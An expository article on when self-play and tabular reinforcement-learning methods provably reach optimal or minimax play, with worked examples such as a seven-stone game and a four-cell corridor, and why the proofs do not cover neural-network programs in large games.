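# When self-play provably reaches optimal play, and why the proof does not cover large games

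## Self-play, full tables and what optimal play means

Self-play is a way of training a game-playing program by having it play both sides of a game and use the results to adjust its play. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions rather than from examples labelled with the right answers. Self-play is best known from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). According to the textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, its successor AlphaZero plays world-class chess, shogi and Go after tens of millions of games against itself, with no prior knowledge beyond a simulator of the rules.

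In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that a broad class of two-player games has a definite value and that a repeated calculation finds it. Later researchers extended the result to programs that learn by playing. Under these theorems, self-play ends in perfect play, but they assume that the program keeps a separate number for every position. Go and chess have far too many positions for that, so AlphaZero and its relatives use neural networks instead, and the theorems as they stand do not cover them.

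### The stone game

Seven stones lie in a pile. Two players take turns removing one stone or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

A position, which computer scientists usually call a state, is everything about the game so far that affects what can happen next. In this game, it is the number of stones left. It doesn't matter how the pile shrank to four or whose turn it is, as long as all values are from the viewpoint of the player to move. In chess, a position includes slightly more than a diagram of the board shows, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved before.

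A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, in every position. "Always take one" is a policy, though a poor one. The value of a position is the expected result from there on, under a given policy or under optimal play, with a win counting +1 and a loss −1. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the optimal value V of a position s in a turn-taking game as

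V(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s, a) − γ V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for the move itself, s′ is the position after it, and γ is a discount factor, which can stay at 1 in a game that is sure to end. The minus sign is there because s′ is the opponent's turn: a position worth +1 to the opponent is worth −1 to the player who hands it over.

We can solve the stone game with this equation by working backwards from the end. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves one or two, so the opponent wins and the value is −1. With four or five left, the player wins by taking one or two respectively, which leaves the opponent with three. With six left, either move leaves four or five, so the opponent wins. With seven left, the player wins by taking one, which leaves six.

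| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the player to move | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Winning move | take 1 | take 2 | none | take 1 | take 2 | none | take 1 |

The pattern holds for any pile. When a player facing a multiple of three takes one or two, the other player takes enough to bring the total to three, which leaves the next smaller multiple of three. Repeating this reply eventually empties the pile, so the winning plan is to leave a multiple of three. Reasoning backward from the end of the game in this way is called backward induction. Ferguson's *Game Theory* applies it to a pile of 21 with up to three chips per turn, where the piles to leave are the multiples of four.

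### One player

Without an opponent, a player faces only chance and the difficulty of the task. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the standard definition of such a one-player game: finitely many positions, finitely many moves, a probability for each next position after each move, and bounded rewards. The value of a policy from a position is the expected sum

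r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

of the rewards it collects. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with every further step.

Garrido-Merchán's example is a corridor of three cells. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to step right, which is worth 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one. Without discounting, both cells would be worth exactly 1, because the walker eventually reaches the right-hand cell. Discounting reduces the value of later rewards. It also keeps the sum of rewards finite in games that could go on forever, which is why so many proofs use it.

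A policy is optimal if its value from every position is at least as high as any other policy's. A one-player game of this kind always has an optimal policy that uses no randomness.

The term "self-play" does not fit single-player games well. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, observe that the two-player method does not carry over directly, so they rank each result against the program's own results in other games. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with look-ahead search, uses the term self-competition for such schemes. In the simplest one, an attempt counts as a win if it beats the best score so far on the same problem, a loss if it falls short, and a draw if it ties.

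The contest is optional, though, since the absolute score can also serve as the reward, as the same review notes. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a one-player AlphaZero that differs from the original only in replacing the win or loss with the program's own total reward. With one player, then, self-play means learning from one's own earlier attempts, and the theorems concern the version that uses the plain score. Trying to set a record is slightly different from trying to score high on average, because a gamble that usually fails may still be the most likely way to beat the record.

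### Two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number describes the result. How well a policy does depends on the opponent, so game theorists judge each policy by its result against the opponent that does best against it. A minimax policy is one with the best worst-case result, and the result it guarantees is the minimax value of the game. In the stone game with seven stones, that value is +1 for the player who starts.

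When players move in turn and see everything, optimal policies need no randomness, as Bai and Jin (2020) recall in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. When they choose at the same moment, they may need it. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin; the first player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has guessed it. Showing heads at random half the time secures an average of 0 against everybody, and no policy secures more. A policy of this sort, which chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities, is a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if players may use mixed strategies, then

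max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and u is the first player's expected result. It makes no difference which player has to commit first, so the game has one value.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax policies, and they all give the same result. Garrido-Merchán stresses that neither fact holds in general outside zero-sum games, where different equilibria can give different results. This is why self-play has clear guarantees in zero-sum games but not in others.

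Exploitability measures how far a policy is from minimax play. It is the minimax value minus the policy's result against the opponent that hurts it most. In matching pennies, a policy that shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round to an opponent who always shows the side that wins more often, so its exploitability is 0.2. "Always take one" does far worse in the stone game. Starting from seven, it loses to an opponent who takes one, then one, then two. The minimax value is +1 and the policy gets −1, so its exploitability is 2, the largest possible.

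Two copies of "always take one" nevertheless give the first player a win every time, which is also the result of perfect play, so the results of self-play alone would not reveal the flaw. Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example of the same problem, a two-position game whose value to the first player is 4.74. One fixed pair of policies gives that player 6.71 because the second player plays badly. A game's result depends on both policies, so evaluating one of them requires searching for the opponent that does best against it.

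Minimax play also does not maximize winnings against weak opponents. If the opponent shows heads 80% of the time, the matching player earns 0 per round with the half-and-half policy and 0.6 by always showing heads, though always showing heads has an exploitability of 1. Minimax policies can differ in their results against a weak opponent. With three stones left, minimax play permits taking one or two, because both moves lose to a perfect opponent. Against an opponent who always takes one, taking one wins and taking two loses.

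A learner that adapts to an opponent's weaknesses can be exploited. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes an opponent who plays badly on purpose, lets the learner adjust, and then switches strategy to exploit the adjustment. A run of victories may also reflect only which opponents the learner faced. Boige and colleagues note that Elo ratings, the chess-style ratings computed from match results, measure strength relative to particular opponents and give no absolute reference.

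### Tables and formulas

In these proofs, a table has a separate entry for every position, or for every position and move. The program can change any entry without affecting the others. The entries can take any combination of values, so the table can always represent the correct one. The stone game needs seven entries for its positions, or thirteen for positions with moves, since a single stone allows only one move. A policy can also be stored in a table, with separate move probabilities for each position.

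A formula uses the same adjustable numbers to estimate the value of every position. Suppose a program estimates the value of a pile of n stones as a + b·n, with two adjustable numbers instead of a table's seven separate entries. The straight line that best fits the seven true values, in squared error, falls from 0.64 at one stone to 0.21 at seven. It rates every pile as good for the player to move, including three and six, which are losses. Lowering a by 1.5 gives the pile of three its true value of −1, but it also lowers every other estimate by 1.5, so the formula then rates all seven piles as losses.

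A better formula, with one number for each remainder on division by three, reproduces all seven values using only three numbers. But choosing that formula requires already knowing the answer. It also fails when the rules change, whereas the table can hold the new values. For example, Ferguson shows that if players may take one, three or four stones, the losing piles are those with remainder 0 or 2 on division by seven.

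A neural network is a formula that uses the same adjustable numbers, called weights, for every position, and it has far fewer weights than the game has positions. Plaat gives two reasons for using one. It fits in limited memory, and it produces estimates for positions that never came up in training, though Plaat says only that these estimates are "hopefully" appropriate.

### What "converges" can mean

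When people say that self-play converges, they may mean that the values converge, that the latest policy converges, or that only the average of all past policies converges.

The values settle when the numbers in the table approach the optimal ones. Boige and colleagues note that in a turn-taking game of at most h moves, value iteration (repeatedly recomputing every entry from the entries that follow it) gives exact values after at most h rounds. The stone game lasts at most seven moves, so seven rounds are enough. The policy may never settle, even when the values do. With three stones left, both moves are worth −1, so a program that breaks ties at random will keep switching between them forever without playing any worse.

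Sometimes the policy itself converges, so the final policy from training, called the last iterate, is the one to keep. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for the KLENT algorithm in two-player zero-sum games of finite length. In a test game with seven positions and two moves in each, the learned policy and values matched the theory after 2,000 practice games, with positions near the end of the game converging first. The policy converges to the optimum of a slightly altered game that adds a bonus for randomness, so it differs from exact minimax play.

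In other cases, the average policy settles even though the latest policy never does. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds, after which both players had shown heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium frequency of 50%. But in every round, each player's current policy was to show one side with certainty, which has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in matching pennies. Keeping only the final policy from such a run therefore loses the near-equilibrium result.

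### The claim

In the limit of unlimited training, a program that learns by self-play reaches optimal play in a one-player game and minimax play in a two-player zero-sum game, provided that

- the game has finitely many positions and moves and bounded rewards, and each player sees the whole position when choosing;
- every game ends within a fixed number of moves, or a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards;
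- the program keeps a table, with a separate entry for every position or for every position and move;
- training returns to every position and every move again and again, without end (full coverage);
- the program corrects its entries by a rule that has a convergence proof, such as value iteration or a suitable form of policy iteration (alternately evaluating the current policy and improving it), and, where it learns from noisy samples, makes corrections that shrink at a suitable rate; and
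- where the proof concerns only the average of past policies, the program finally plays that average.

This form of the claim does not apply to games with hidden cards, which have their own theorems. The stone game's rules meet the first two conditions, and a table with thirteen entries meets the third. Coverage depends on how the program trains. Two copies that always take one stone go through all seven pile sizes but never try six of the thirteen possible moves.

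According to Plaat, table methods that learn from samples converge to the correct values if they sample positions and moves often enough. Garrido-Merchán traces the result for two players to Shapley's theorem and, where the program learns from samples, to a 1999 analysis by Csaba Szepesvári and Michael Littman.

Those theorems describe the limit but don't bound how much play it takes to reach it. As late as 2020, Bai and Jin called it largely open whether self-play could be provably effective when the program must also explore a game it does not know. They gave an algorithm whose total shortfall against worst-case opponents grows roughly with the square root of the number of moves played, so the average shortfall per move shrinks towards zero. The amount of play needed for their guarantee grows with the square of the number of positions.

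## Why repeated self-improvement reaches the best policy for one player

A program without an opponent can improve by repeating two steps. It works out how much its current policy is worth from every position, then switches to whatever moves would have done better. A theorem that goes back to Ronald Howard's work of 1960 shows that this leads to the best policy. The result isn't obvious, because a player who only changes moves that look bad under the current policy might get stuck with a worse one, just as a climber who only steps uphill can end up on a low hill.

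### The policy improvement theorem

Call the current policy π. Let Vπ(s) be the value of position s under π, and let Qπ(s, a) be the value of making move a in position s once and following π from then on. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, state the theorem as follows. If a new policy π′ satisfies

Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) in every position s,

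then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every position s.

The proof starts from a condition about a player who changes one move and then returns to the old policy. It extends this one move at a time to reach a conclusion about a player who never returns to that policy.

1. Follow π′ for one move and π afterwards. By the condition, this is worth at least Vπ from every position.
2. Follow π′ for two moves and π afterwards. After the first move the player is in some position s′ with one move of π′ left to make, and by step 1 that is worth at least Vπ(s′). So two moves of π′ are at least as good as one.
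3. The same reasoning covers a third move, a fourth and so on. An extra move of π′ never lowers the value.
4. Following π′ for n moves differs from following it forever only in what happens after move n. Discounting multiplies that difference by γⁿ, which shrinks to zero. So following π′ forever is worth at least Vπ.

If the new move is strictly better in some position, the new policy has a strictly higher value from that position, because step 1 raises the value and the later steps cannot lower it.

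Policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly. The program evaluates its policy exactly, switches in each position to the move with the highest Qπ, keeps the old move if it ties for the highest, and evaluates again. Every round with a switch produces a policy that is better in at least one position and no worse in any other, so no policy can repeat. A game with n positions and m moves in each has only mⁿ policies that use no randomness, so the process must stop.

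The process stops at a policy π when no single change of move helps. No combination of changes can help either, and the proof uses the same four steps with the inequality reversed. Take any rival policy σ. Playing one move of σ and then following π is worth at most Vπ, so playing two moves of σ first is also worth at most Vπ, and so on, until following σ forever is worth at most Vπ. Therefore π is optimal, as Tsitsiklis (2002) also notes in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*.

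The theorem applies only when the program's table holds the true values of the current policy. Otherwise, the program can still choose moves that score higher in the table, but the resulting policy may not be better, as *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper also shows that the program need not switch entirely to the highest-scoring move. It can instead multiply each move's probability by exp(Q/η), where Q is the move's score and η sets how cautious the change is, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This also raises the expected score, provided every move starts with a nonzero probability.

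### Four cells, four rounds

A walker in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, moves one cell left or right at each step. Leaving by the left end earns a reward of 0.5, leaving by the right end earns 1, and no other move earns anything. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The starting policy is to go left in every cell.

Under that policy, cell 1 is worth 0.5, cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, cell 3 is worth 0.405 and cell 4 is worth 0.3645. The program then checks each cell for a better move. Stepping right from cell 4 gives a reward of 1, which is more than 0.3645, so the program switches to that move. Stepping right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, which is worth 0.3645 under the old policy, or 0.328 after discounting. That is less than the 0.405 for going left, so the program keeps the wrong move in cell 3 for now, as it does in cells 1 and 2.

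| Policies in turn | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left, 0.5 | left, 0.45 | left, 0.405 | left, 0.3645 |
| After round 1 | left, 0.5 | left, 0.45 | left, 0.405 | right, 1 |
| After round 2 | left, 0.5 | left, 0.45 | right, 0.9 | right, 1 |
| After round 3 | left, 0.5 | right, 0.81 | right, 0.9 | right, 1 |
| After round 4 | right, 0.729 | right, 0.81 | right, 0.9 | right, 1 |

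Each round corrects one more cell, starting at the right, because going right from a cell looks better than going left only once the next cell's value includes the larger reward. A fifth check leads to no changes. The two moves are closest in value in cell 2, where going left would be worth 0.656 and going right is worth 0.81. The corridor has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and the program went through five of them.

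### Value iteration and its error bound

Policy iteration evaluates each policy completely before changing it. Value iteration skips the evaluation and works on a single table of values. In each sweep it replaces every entry by

V(s) ← max over moves a of [ R(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next positions s′) ].

This is the one-player form of the equation from the stone game. It has no minus sign because the same player moves again. Replacing the arrow with an equals sign gives the Bellman equation, which the optimal values satisfy.

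The proof that the sweeps converge compares two tables, V and W, whose entries differ by at most d. For any given move, the reward is the same under both tables and the average over next positions differs by at most d, so the bracket differs by at most γd. The maximum over moves also differs by at most γd. If the best move under V scores x, the same move scores at least x − γd under W, so the best score under W is at least that high, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. One sweep therefore multiplies the largest difference between two tables by at most γ, which makes the update a contraction.

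Now let W be the table of optimal values, which a sweep leaves unchanged. Then

error after k sweeps ≤ γᵏ × initial error,

where the error is the largest over all positions. At γ = 0.9 an initial error of 1 is at most 0.0108 after 43 sweeps and 0.0097 after 44, so 44 sweeps are enough to get below 0.01. At γ = 0.99 the same reduction takes 459.

The contraction also shows that the Bellman equation has only one solution, because two solutions a distance d apart would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0 because γ < 1. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022) lists this result with two others for discounted problems with bounded rewards: value iteration converges from any starting table, and a policy is optimal exactly when its move attains the maximum in the Bellman equation in every position.

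The bound is for the worst case, and value iteration converges much faster in the corridor. Starting from zeros, it has the exact values after four sweeps. Starting from a table that is 1 too high everywhere, it needs ten. It is slow when the game has no end to work back from. Suppose such a game has one position and one move, which gives a reward of 1 on every turn. The true value is 10. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and is still 0.097 short after 44 sweeps. Policy iteration solves V = 1 + 0.9V and gets 10 at once. Bertsekas describes exact policy iteration as Newton's method applied to the Bellman equation, and as much faster than value iteration, though each round requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per position.

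### Learning by playing: Q-learning

Both methods are planning: they need to know the chance of every outcome of every move. A program that learns by playing only observes what happened. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an entry Q(s, a) for every position and move. After making move a in position s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b) ].

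The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new result. *Q-Learning and Enhanced Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2012) describes the method as a sampled version of value iteration, and the proof follows that description. In the slippery corridor of the previous section, a step succeeds with probability 0.8. Using the correct values, the bracket for stepping right from the middle cell is 1 when the step succeeds and about 0.878 when it fails. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the correct value, 0.976. So each update is a value-iteration update plus noise that averages to zero.

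Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the program tries every move in every position without end and if the step sizes for each entry satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The program must keep trying every move forever because an entry it stops updating keeps its value, right or wrong. For example, suppose the program starts in cell 1 of the four-cell corridor with a table of zeros and always picks the highest entry. If it happens to go left first, it earns 0.5 and will always go left from that cell, so it never finds the 0.729 it could get by going right. A small fixed probability of a random move prevents this.

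The sum of the steps must be infinite so that the influence of the starting table fades to zero. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, an entry keeps half of its starting value however long training lasts. The sum of the squared steps must be finite to limit the noise. Each result adds noise with a variance proportional to α², so when the squares have a finite sum, the total noise still to come becomes arbitrarily small as training continues. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes this precise using *martingale convergence*, a theorem about running sums whose next term averages zero given everything before it. With a constant step of 0.1, the entry would keep fluctuating, with a spread about 23% of that of a single result. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions.

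Once the noise is dealt with, the contraction brings the entries to their optimal values. If every entry is within d of its optimal value, each update moves its entry, on average, toward a point within γd of that value. All the entries eventually come within a distance slightly larger than γd but still smaller than d, and the argument repeats from that smaller distance.

Watkins and Peter Dayan published a convergence proof for Q-learning in 1992, covering discounted games and undiscounted games that end under every policy. In 1994 Tsitsiklis placed Q-learning in a general theory of noisy updates that change different table entries at different times. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verifies the convergence result in the proof-checking language Lean.

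Q-learning's update uses the best next entry even if the program then makes a random move, so exploring doesn't distort the values. If a learner instead evaluates the policy it actually plays, its random moves affect the values. The theorems in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) therefore include conditions on how the learner explores. To reach optimal play, such a learner has to explore forever but less and less often.

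### Why finished games are harder

Q-learning updates each entry using other entries. A program could instead play each game to the end and use the actual result, as AlphaZero does when it learns to estimate values. In the simplest such method, Monte Carlo exploring starts, each game begins from a randomly chosen position and first move. The program then plays the move with the highest entry in each position, and each entry is the average result of the games in which that move was played from that position. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook calls the method's convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

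The results of finished games depend on the current policy, which can change abruptly. Suppose the program goes right in cells 1 to 3 of the corridor, and its table entries for left and right in cell 4 are nearly equal. If "right" is ahead by 0.001, the four cells are worth 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If "left" is ahead by the same amount, the walker moves between cells 3 and 4 forever, and every cell is worth 0. Two nearly identical tables can therefore produce very different targets, so the update is not a contraction and the Q-learning proof does not apply.

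In 2002, Tsitsiklis gave another proof of convergence to the optimum, for optimistic policy iteration. In this family of methods, which includes exploring starts, the program changes its policy before it has finished evaluating it. He tracked how far any table entry exceeds the value that one value-iteration sweep would give it. If all entries move towards their targets at the same rate, that excess shrinks to zero. Each policy is then worth at least what the table shows, apart from a vanishing error, so the entries tend upwards to the optimum. The original proof had a gap because it started a comparison at a time that depended on the future of the process. Tsitsiklis repaired it in *Errata On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2020).

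The equal rate is a strong requirement because it means starting games from every position and move equally often, or adjusting the step sizes to compensate. Yuanlong Chen (*On the convergence of optimistic policy iteration for stochastic shortest path problem*, 2018) and Jun Liu (*On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, 2020) kept that requirement and extended the result to undiscounted games that end whatever the player does. Wang and Ross (*On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, 2020) proved convergence without requiring equal rates for games in which optimal play never returns to the same position. Such games include blackjack and every game without chance, such as the four-cell corridor.

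Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov decision processes*, needed no restriction on the game's structure, but they needed γ below 1/2. Their example of failure above 1/2 has one position and two moves, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, both leading back to the same position. At γ = 0.9, always making the good move scores 10. Starting with the bad move and then following the good policy scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, while starting with the good move and then following the bad policy scores only 1. An unlucky schedule of updates can therefore keep the two moves' entries overtaking each other forever, even if the program never stops trying both. This can't happen when γ is below 1/2, because the bad move never scores more than γ/(1 − γ), which is then less than 1, and the good move always scores at least 1. The same ratio is the contraction factor in their proof, where it must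 be below 1, but at γ = 0.9 it is 9.

Most applications use a discount factor well above 1/2, so a result by Oliviers and Vinnicombe is more useful. They proved that the rates only have to match among the moves within each position, and can differ widely between positions. Suppose the current move's entry is 0.5, a rival's is 0.4, and both go halfway towards their true values under the current policy. The rival can overtake only if its true value is higher by more than 0.1. Without noise, every switch is therefore an improvement, and the policy improvement theorem applies. If only the rival's entry is updated, it can overtake even when its true value is lower. For example, if the true values are 0.9 for the current move and 0.8 for the rival, a rival entry that goes all the way to 0.8 passes the current move's entry, which is still 0.5. Noise can make individual switches bad, but at every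 moment there is at least some fixed chance that the next switch is a good one, or that an optimal policy stays in place for good. Because there are finitely many policies, the program eventually settles on an optimal one.

If the table's entries are not updated at matching rates, the method can fail, even with a full table and every move tried endlessly. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives an example with three positions in a ring, where moving to the next position gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0. A rule that depends on the current table picks each start. In 99.6% of runs the entries settled near 1.615, while the best policy is worth about 5.26. The good moves had been updated more often, so under simple averaging each new result changed their entries less, and the bad moves' entries kept catching up. Dividing each step size by the probability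 of picking that first move in that position provably fixes this.

That program updated only the first move of each game. The textbook version updates every move played, and the same researchers tested it on a ring of 13 positions, running 40,000 simulations of a billion steps each. Runs that began later in training were more likely to stay trapped. By the researchers' fitted formula, about 19% escaped from the earliest starts and about 0.01% from the latest. This is strong evidence but not proof, and it again depends on starting positions chosen in response to the table. The simulations therefore don't refute Delattre and Fournier, who believe that their version, which draws its starting positions from a fixed distribution, converges for larger γ too.

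*Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Chen, 2026) proves that a program that stores one value per position can fail to settle on a policy when it updates positions at fixed frequencies. In the paper's example, the program updates three positions 2%, 18% and 80% of the time, using the same step size for all three. With positive probability, it cycles through six policies forever.

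### Expert iteration and ranked reward

Policy iteration looks one move ahead, while expert iteration searches several moves ahead. The search, called the "expert", uses the current policy's values for the positions where it stops. The program then copies the search's choices into its policy, the "apprentice", and the next search uses the improved policy. In the corridor, an exact search two moves deep corrects two cells per round, so it needs two rounds instead of four, and one four moves deep needs only one round.

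Oren and colleagues prove a general version of this for a program that may change its moves only in a certain set of positions. The best change is the solution of a smaller game on those positions, in which the old policy takes over whenever play leaves the set. For example, if only cells 3 and 4 may change, the solution is to go right in both, which the two-move search finds in its first round. An exact search keeps the guarantee of the policy improvement theorem, but a search that samples lines of play or relies on estimated values only approximates it.

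Expert iteration works with either the plain score or a comparison with the program's own past results. Laterre and colleagues use such a comparison, called ranked reward. The program wins if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent scores, such as the 75th, and a coin toss decides ties. This threshold rises as the program improves, so the program always faces an opponent of roughly its own strength.

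While the bar is fixed, this is an ordinary one-player game with fixed rewards, and the theorems apply. When the bar moves, the rewards change and the theorems no longer apply. In a game without chance, a moving bar never favors worse play, because a higher score never ranks below a lower one. In a game with chance, it can keep a program on a bad policy. Suppose a safe move always scores 0.6, and a gamble scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A program that always gambles scores 1 in 30% of its recent games, so the 75th percentile is 1. The safe move then always counts as a loss, while the gamble reaches the bar 30% of the time. The program therefore keeps gambling and averages 0.3, although the safe move would give it 0.6.

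### Which optimal policy the program reaches

Many games have several optimal policies, and the theorems guarantee only that repeated improvement reaches one of them. In policy iteration, which one it reaches depends on the rule for breaking ties. The choice can matter because policies with the same average return can differ in risk. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one optimal move always returns 2 and another returns 4 or 0 with equal probability.

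A common way to single out one policy is to penalize the program for departing from a reference policy, such as one that picks all moves with equal probability. The penalty is a measure of how far the move probabilities differ from the reference, multiplied by a number τ called the temperature. For any τ above 0, exactly one policy is best, though it is slightly worse than optimal in the original game. Jhaveri and colleagues studied what happens as τ shrinks to zero. With a full table, the policy converges to a single optimal policy, the one that stays closest to the reference over the whole course of play.

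That policy may choose some optimal moves more often than others. Suppose moves A and B are both optimal, but A leads to a position where both available moves are optimal, and B to a position where only one of two is. To play optimally, the program has to depart from the equal-probability reference after B but not after A. The penalty for departing lowers B's value relative to A's by an amount proportional to τ. Because the formula for the move probabilities divides values by τ, the preference for A doesn't fade as τ shrinks. At γ = 0.9, the program ends up choosing A about 65% of the time.

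Computing the values at a much lower temperature than the one used for choosing moves, for example τ² for the values and τ for the moves, removes this effect. The policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal moves. If the reference policy picks all moves equally often, the limit picks all optimal moves equally often. In a test with three positions and two moves, the ordinary method settled on one of two optimal moves in the first position, while the modified method played both equally. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how low the temperature must be to come within a given distance of that limit.

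## How self-play reaches minimax in two-player games

In a one-player game, the reward for a move stays the same when the program's policy changes. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so a move that beats the current copy may lose to a later one. If the game must end, a proof can work backwards from the last moves, to which the opponent has no reply. If positions can recur, there are no last moves to start from, so the proofs rely on discounting instead.

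### Games that must end

Section one gave the equation for a turn-taking game. With the discount factor at 1 it reads

V(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s, a) − V(s′) ].

Programmers call this the negamax equation because it uses a single maximum with a minus sign instead of separate equations for the maximizing and minimizing players. In a game with dice, the equation uses the average of V(s′) over the possible next positions instead of a single V(s′).

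To show why value iteration with this equation finishes, we number each position by the largest number of moves that can still follow it. In the stone game, a pile of n stones has number n.

1. In a position numbered 1, every move ends the game, so the bracket contains only the reward. The first sweep gets these positions right, whatever the starting table.
2. Suppose that after k sweeps every position numbered k or lower is right. From a position numbered k + 1, every move ends the game or leads to one of those positions, so the next sweep computes its value from correct entries.
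3. Later sweeps recompute the same correct values, so nothing already settled changes.

A game that lasts at most h moves therefore needs at most h sweeps. The argument uses no discount factor and holds however large the errors in the starting table are. Here is the stone game, starting from a table of zeros.

| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After sweep 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
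| After sweep 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After sweep 5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Five sweeps are enough here, two fewer than the bound. A position is a win if any one move from it wins, so the pile of five gets its value as soon as the pile of three has one, even if the pile of four does not. A loss takes longer to establish because every move has to be shown to lose.

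### The same induction for a program that plays itself

Suppose a self-play learner keeps an entry Q(s, a) for every position and move, plays both sides, and after each move corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r − max over b of Q(s′, b) ].

This is Q-learning with a minus sign, because the opponent moves at s′ and the best entry there is the opponent's value. If the move ends the game, the bracket is just r. Each correction changes the opponent as well as the player, so the targets for most entries keep changing at first.

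Some targets are fixed, though. In the stone game, taking the last one or two stones always earns +1, regardless of the rest of the table, so the entries for those moves approach +1. Taking one stone from two leaves the opponent a single stone, so that entry then approaches −1. With three stones left, both moves leave the opponent a pile whose value in the table is now about +1, so both entries approach −1. The problem at four stones is then fixed, with taking one worth +1 and taking two worth −1, because the opponent, though still learning, has nothing left to learn about the smaller piles.

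Instead of working through the piles in this order, the program can play whole games from seven stones and correct every entry along the way. Early corrections for large piles use wrong targets, but later corrections gradually remove those errors, as long as the program keeps trying every move and the step sizes add up to infinity.

The induction takes one more step for a learner that estimates the value of the policy it actually plays, because the policy at later positions has to settle too. KLENT, the algorithm in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, is a learner of this kind. In each position it sets the new probability of a move in proportion to

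exp( [ Q(s, a) + β log π(a|s) ] / (τ + β) ),

where π is the current policy, the temperature τ sets the size of a bonus for randomness, and β sets the penalty for changing the policy abruptly.

The proof again starts from positions where every move ends the game. The values there depend only on the rewards, so the estimates become correct after enough updates. Now compare two moves a and b, and let z be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Dividing one probability by the other turns the update into

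z ← [ β z + Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ] / (τ + β).

This update has one fixed point, z = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / τ, and each update multiplies the distance from it by β/(τ + β). With the settings from KLENT's board-game experiments, τ = 0.03 and β = 0.1, the factor is 0.77, so the distance halves in fewer than three updates. The policy in these last positions converges, which fixes the values one move earlier, and the same calculation then applies there.

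The theorem states one assumption, that the game has a fixed maximum length. Its proof also requires that the value estimates at each position become correct after enough updates. A table of estimates meets that requirement if play keeps returning to every move, but a neural network may not. The theorem therefore does not settle what happens in KLENT's own board-game experiments, which use networks.

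The length limit also means that a game can't return to an earlier position. Hex and Othello meet the limit because the board fills up. Chess meets it if the rules end long games, but then the description of a position has to include whatever the cut-off rule counts. Otherwise the same arrangement of pieces could have one value early in the game and another just before the cut-off.

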